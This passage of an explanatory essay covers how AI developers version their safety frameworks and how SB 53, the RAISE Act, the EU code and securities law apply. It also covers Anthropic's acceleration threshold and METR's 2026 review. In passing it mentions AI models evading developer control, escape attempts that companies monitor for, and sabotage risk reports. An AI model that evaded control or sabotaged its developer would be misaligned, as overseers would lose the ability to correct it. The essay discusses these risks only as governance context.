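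Anthropic had left another important change out of the log in 2024. The first version of the policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The log entry for that version covers what Anthropic called the most notable changes, from testing intervals to new reports, but not this one. It describes the company as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which would have made the promise seem firmer than it was to anyone who relied on the log.

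A careful reader could still have found the wider exception, because Anthropic had kept both versions online. A change log is the company's own summary, and it is most useful when readers can check it against the full texts.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It paused the general release of new advanced models that November, but its critics could no longer point to a rule that would have required it to.

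### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind record changes

OpenAI keeps the best record for the Model Spec, its behaviour specification. It publishes dated versions, keeps older ones online and lists changes in its release notes, so readers can usually look up the text that applied on a particular date. But even a complete record of changes to the Model Spec shows very little about how alignment methods changed.

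OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had fewer and larger revisions. When OpenAI updated it in April 2025, it published a list of changes with the new text. The list included a provision, similar to Anthropic's exception, that OpenAI might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Steven Adler complained that the list omitted a change to the testing of fine-tuned models. He could show the omission because the earlier framework was still available.

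Google DeepMind numbers the versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. It published the first version in May 2024, the second in February 2025 and the third in September 2025, and explained each revision in a blog post.

### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law on the legal database AGORA, defines this framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days".

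A company can therefore still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and gives a reason. The California State Assembly noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic claimed only that the law would stop companies from abandoning such practices "quietly".

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. If only the compliance framework counts under the law, the 30-day rule did not cover Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. But the law's definition depends on a document's contents, not its title, so a regulator might argue that the voluntary policy also counts. Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 of the policy, so it would probably have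 met the rule anyway.

The rule almost certainly doesn't cover general strategy statements. OpenAI's 2022 post, Anthropic's core views and Google DeepMind's 2025 paper explain research directions and don't set out the protocols that the law describes. The law doesn't apply to MIRI at all, because it covers only organisations that train very large models.

California's ban on false statements is wider and applies wherever the statement appears. A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model evades its developer's control and causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in one incident.

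If Larkfield AI, the imaginary company whose strategy kept changing, wrote on its strategy page that it monitored all of its most dangerous models for escape attempts while knowing it had stopped, it could well break the law. If it wrote that scalable oversight was its most promising method and changed its mind a year later, the original statement would have been true when it was made. The law also exempts a statement made "in good faith" that was "reasonable under the circumstances". The law doesn't specify whether a company makes a new statement each day it leaves an outdated page online. This matters most for a lapse, where the text was once accurate and nobody has changed it since.

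New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely, and the New York State Senate text defines a framework in the same way. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the Act also has the 30-day rule and a ban on false statements. But the Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, which California's agency lacks. The department might use this power to require a proper change log, although the Act doesn't oblige it to.

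The penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws may also face a federal challenge, because President Trump has directed agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

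The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a version history. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give each update of their safety framework a version number, a date and a changelog that explains "how and why" they changed it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template with a changelog section to help companies satisfy both the code and SB 53.

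Under the code, signatories must give the EU's AI Office access to the full framework, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risks. Like the American laws, the code covers the processes a company uses to assess and reduce severe risks. A company could therefore follow every update rule in the code and both laws without revising a strategy page from 2022.

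### A threshold, an outside review and a share offering

Anthropic's record of changes became particularly useful in November 2026, when the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold had changed several times over the previous year.

Until February, Anthropic had two thresholds of this kind. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and Anthropic would then have to publish a case that it had dealt with the resulting risks. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that its newest model had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold. A critic could reasonably suspect that Anthropic removed it because a model was about to reach it. In its defence, Anthropic had already published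 a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, and the new version required regular risk reports on all its public models.

The remaining threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, not just making researchers twice as productive. In July Anthropic added that a steady or falling rate of progress would not count, even if AI was the only reason it had not fallen further. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI's help keeps it at that old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed.

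On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with research. Anthropic's threshold compares different years and covers a wider range of tasks, so METR's estimate alone doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed it, though the estimate came close enough to make the question pressing.

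METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders can seldom test a company's account of itself this directly, but METR could compare the report with the company's data because it was dated and covered a definite period. The core views contain few claims about the present that anyone could test this way.

Readers can see that a qualified outsider disagreed with the company, but they still have to take much of the review on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

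Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It said it based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the speed-up is observed or expected. The announcement leaves some doubt about whether any existing model counts as "highly capable", the category for which Anthropic must get an outside review if it heavily redacts a risk report.

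The form of the announcement matters because US securities law holds companies to a stricter standard in such filings than on their blogs. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration document misstated a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep investors from being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The US Supreme Court has also held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about the basis for that opinion. Anthropic made that kind of complaint harder to bring by stating that it was relying on expectations.

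The Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system also provides a version history, because it keeps public filings and their amendments online. Anyone can compare Anthropic's November text with the October text.

Other rules apply to what a listed company writes elsewhere, including on its website. Under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement connected with trading in the company's shares, but they must show that the company knew the statement was wrong or was reckless. An alignment strategy could fall under this rule if it contained a false claim that investors cared about, such as that the company had a working method for controlling its most valuable models. Courts usually treat vague ambitions as too general to mislead anyone, and most research plans are fairly vague.

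An investor would find it especially hard to sue over a page like the core views, because Anthropic could point to the date at the top and argue that the page described the company's position in March 2023. American courts disagree about when, if ever, a company has to update a statement that was true when it was made.
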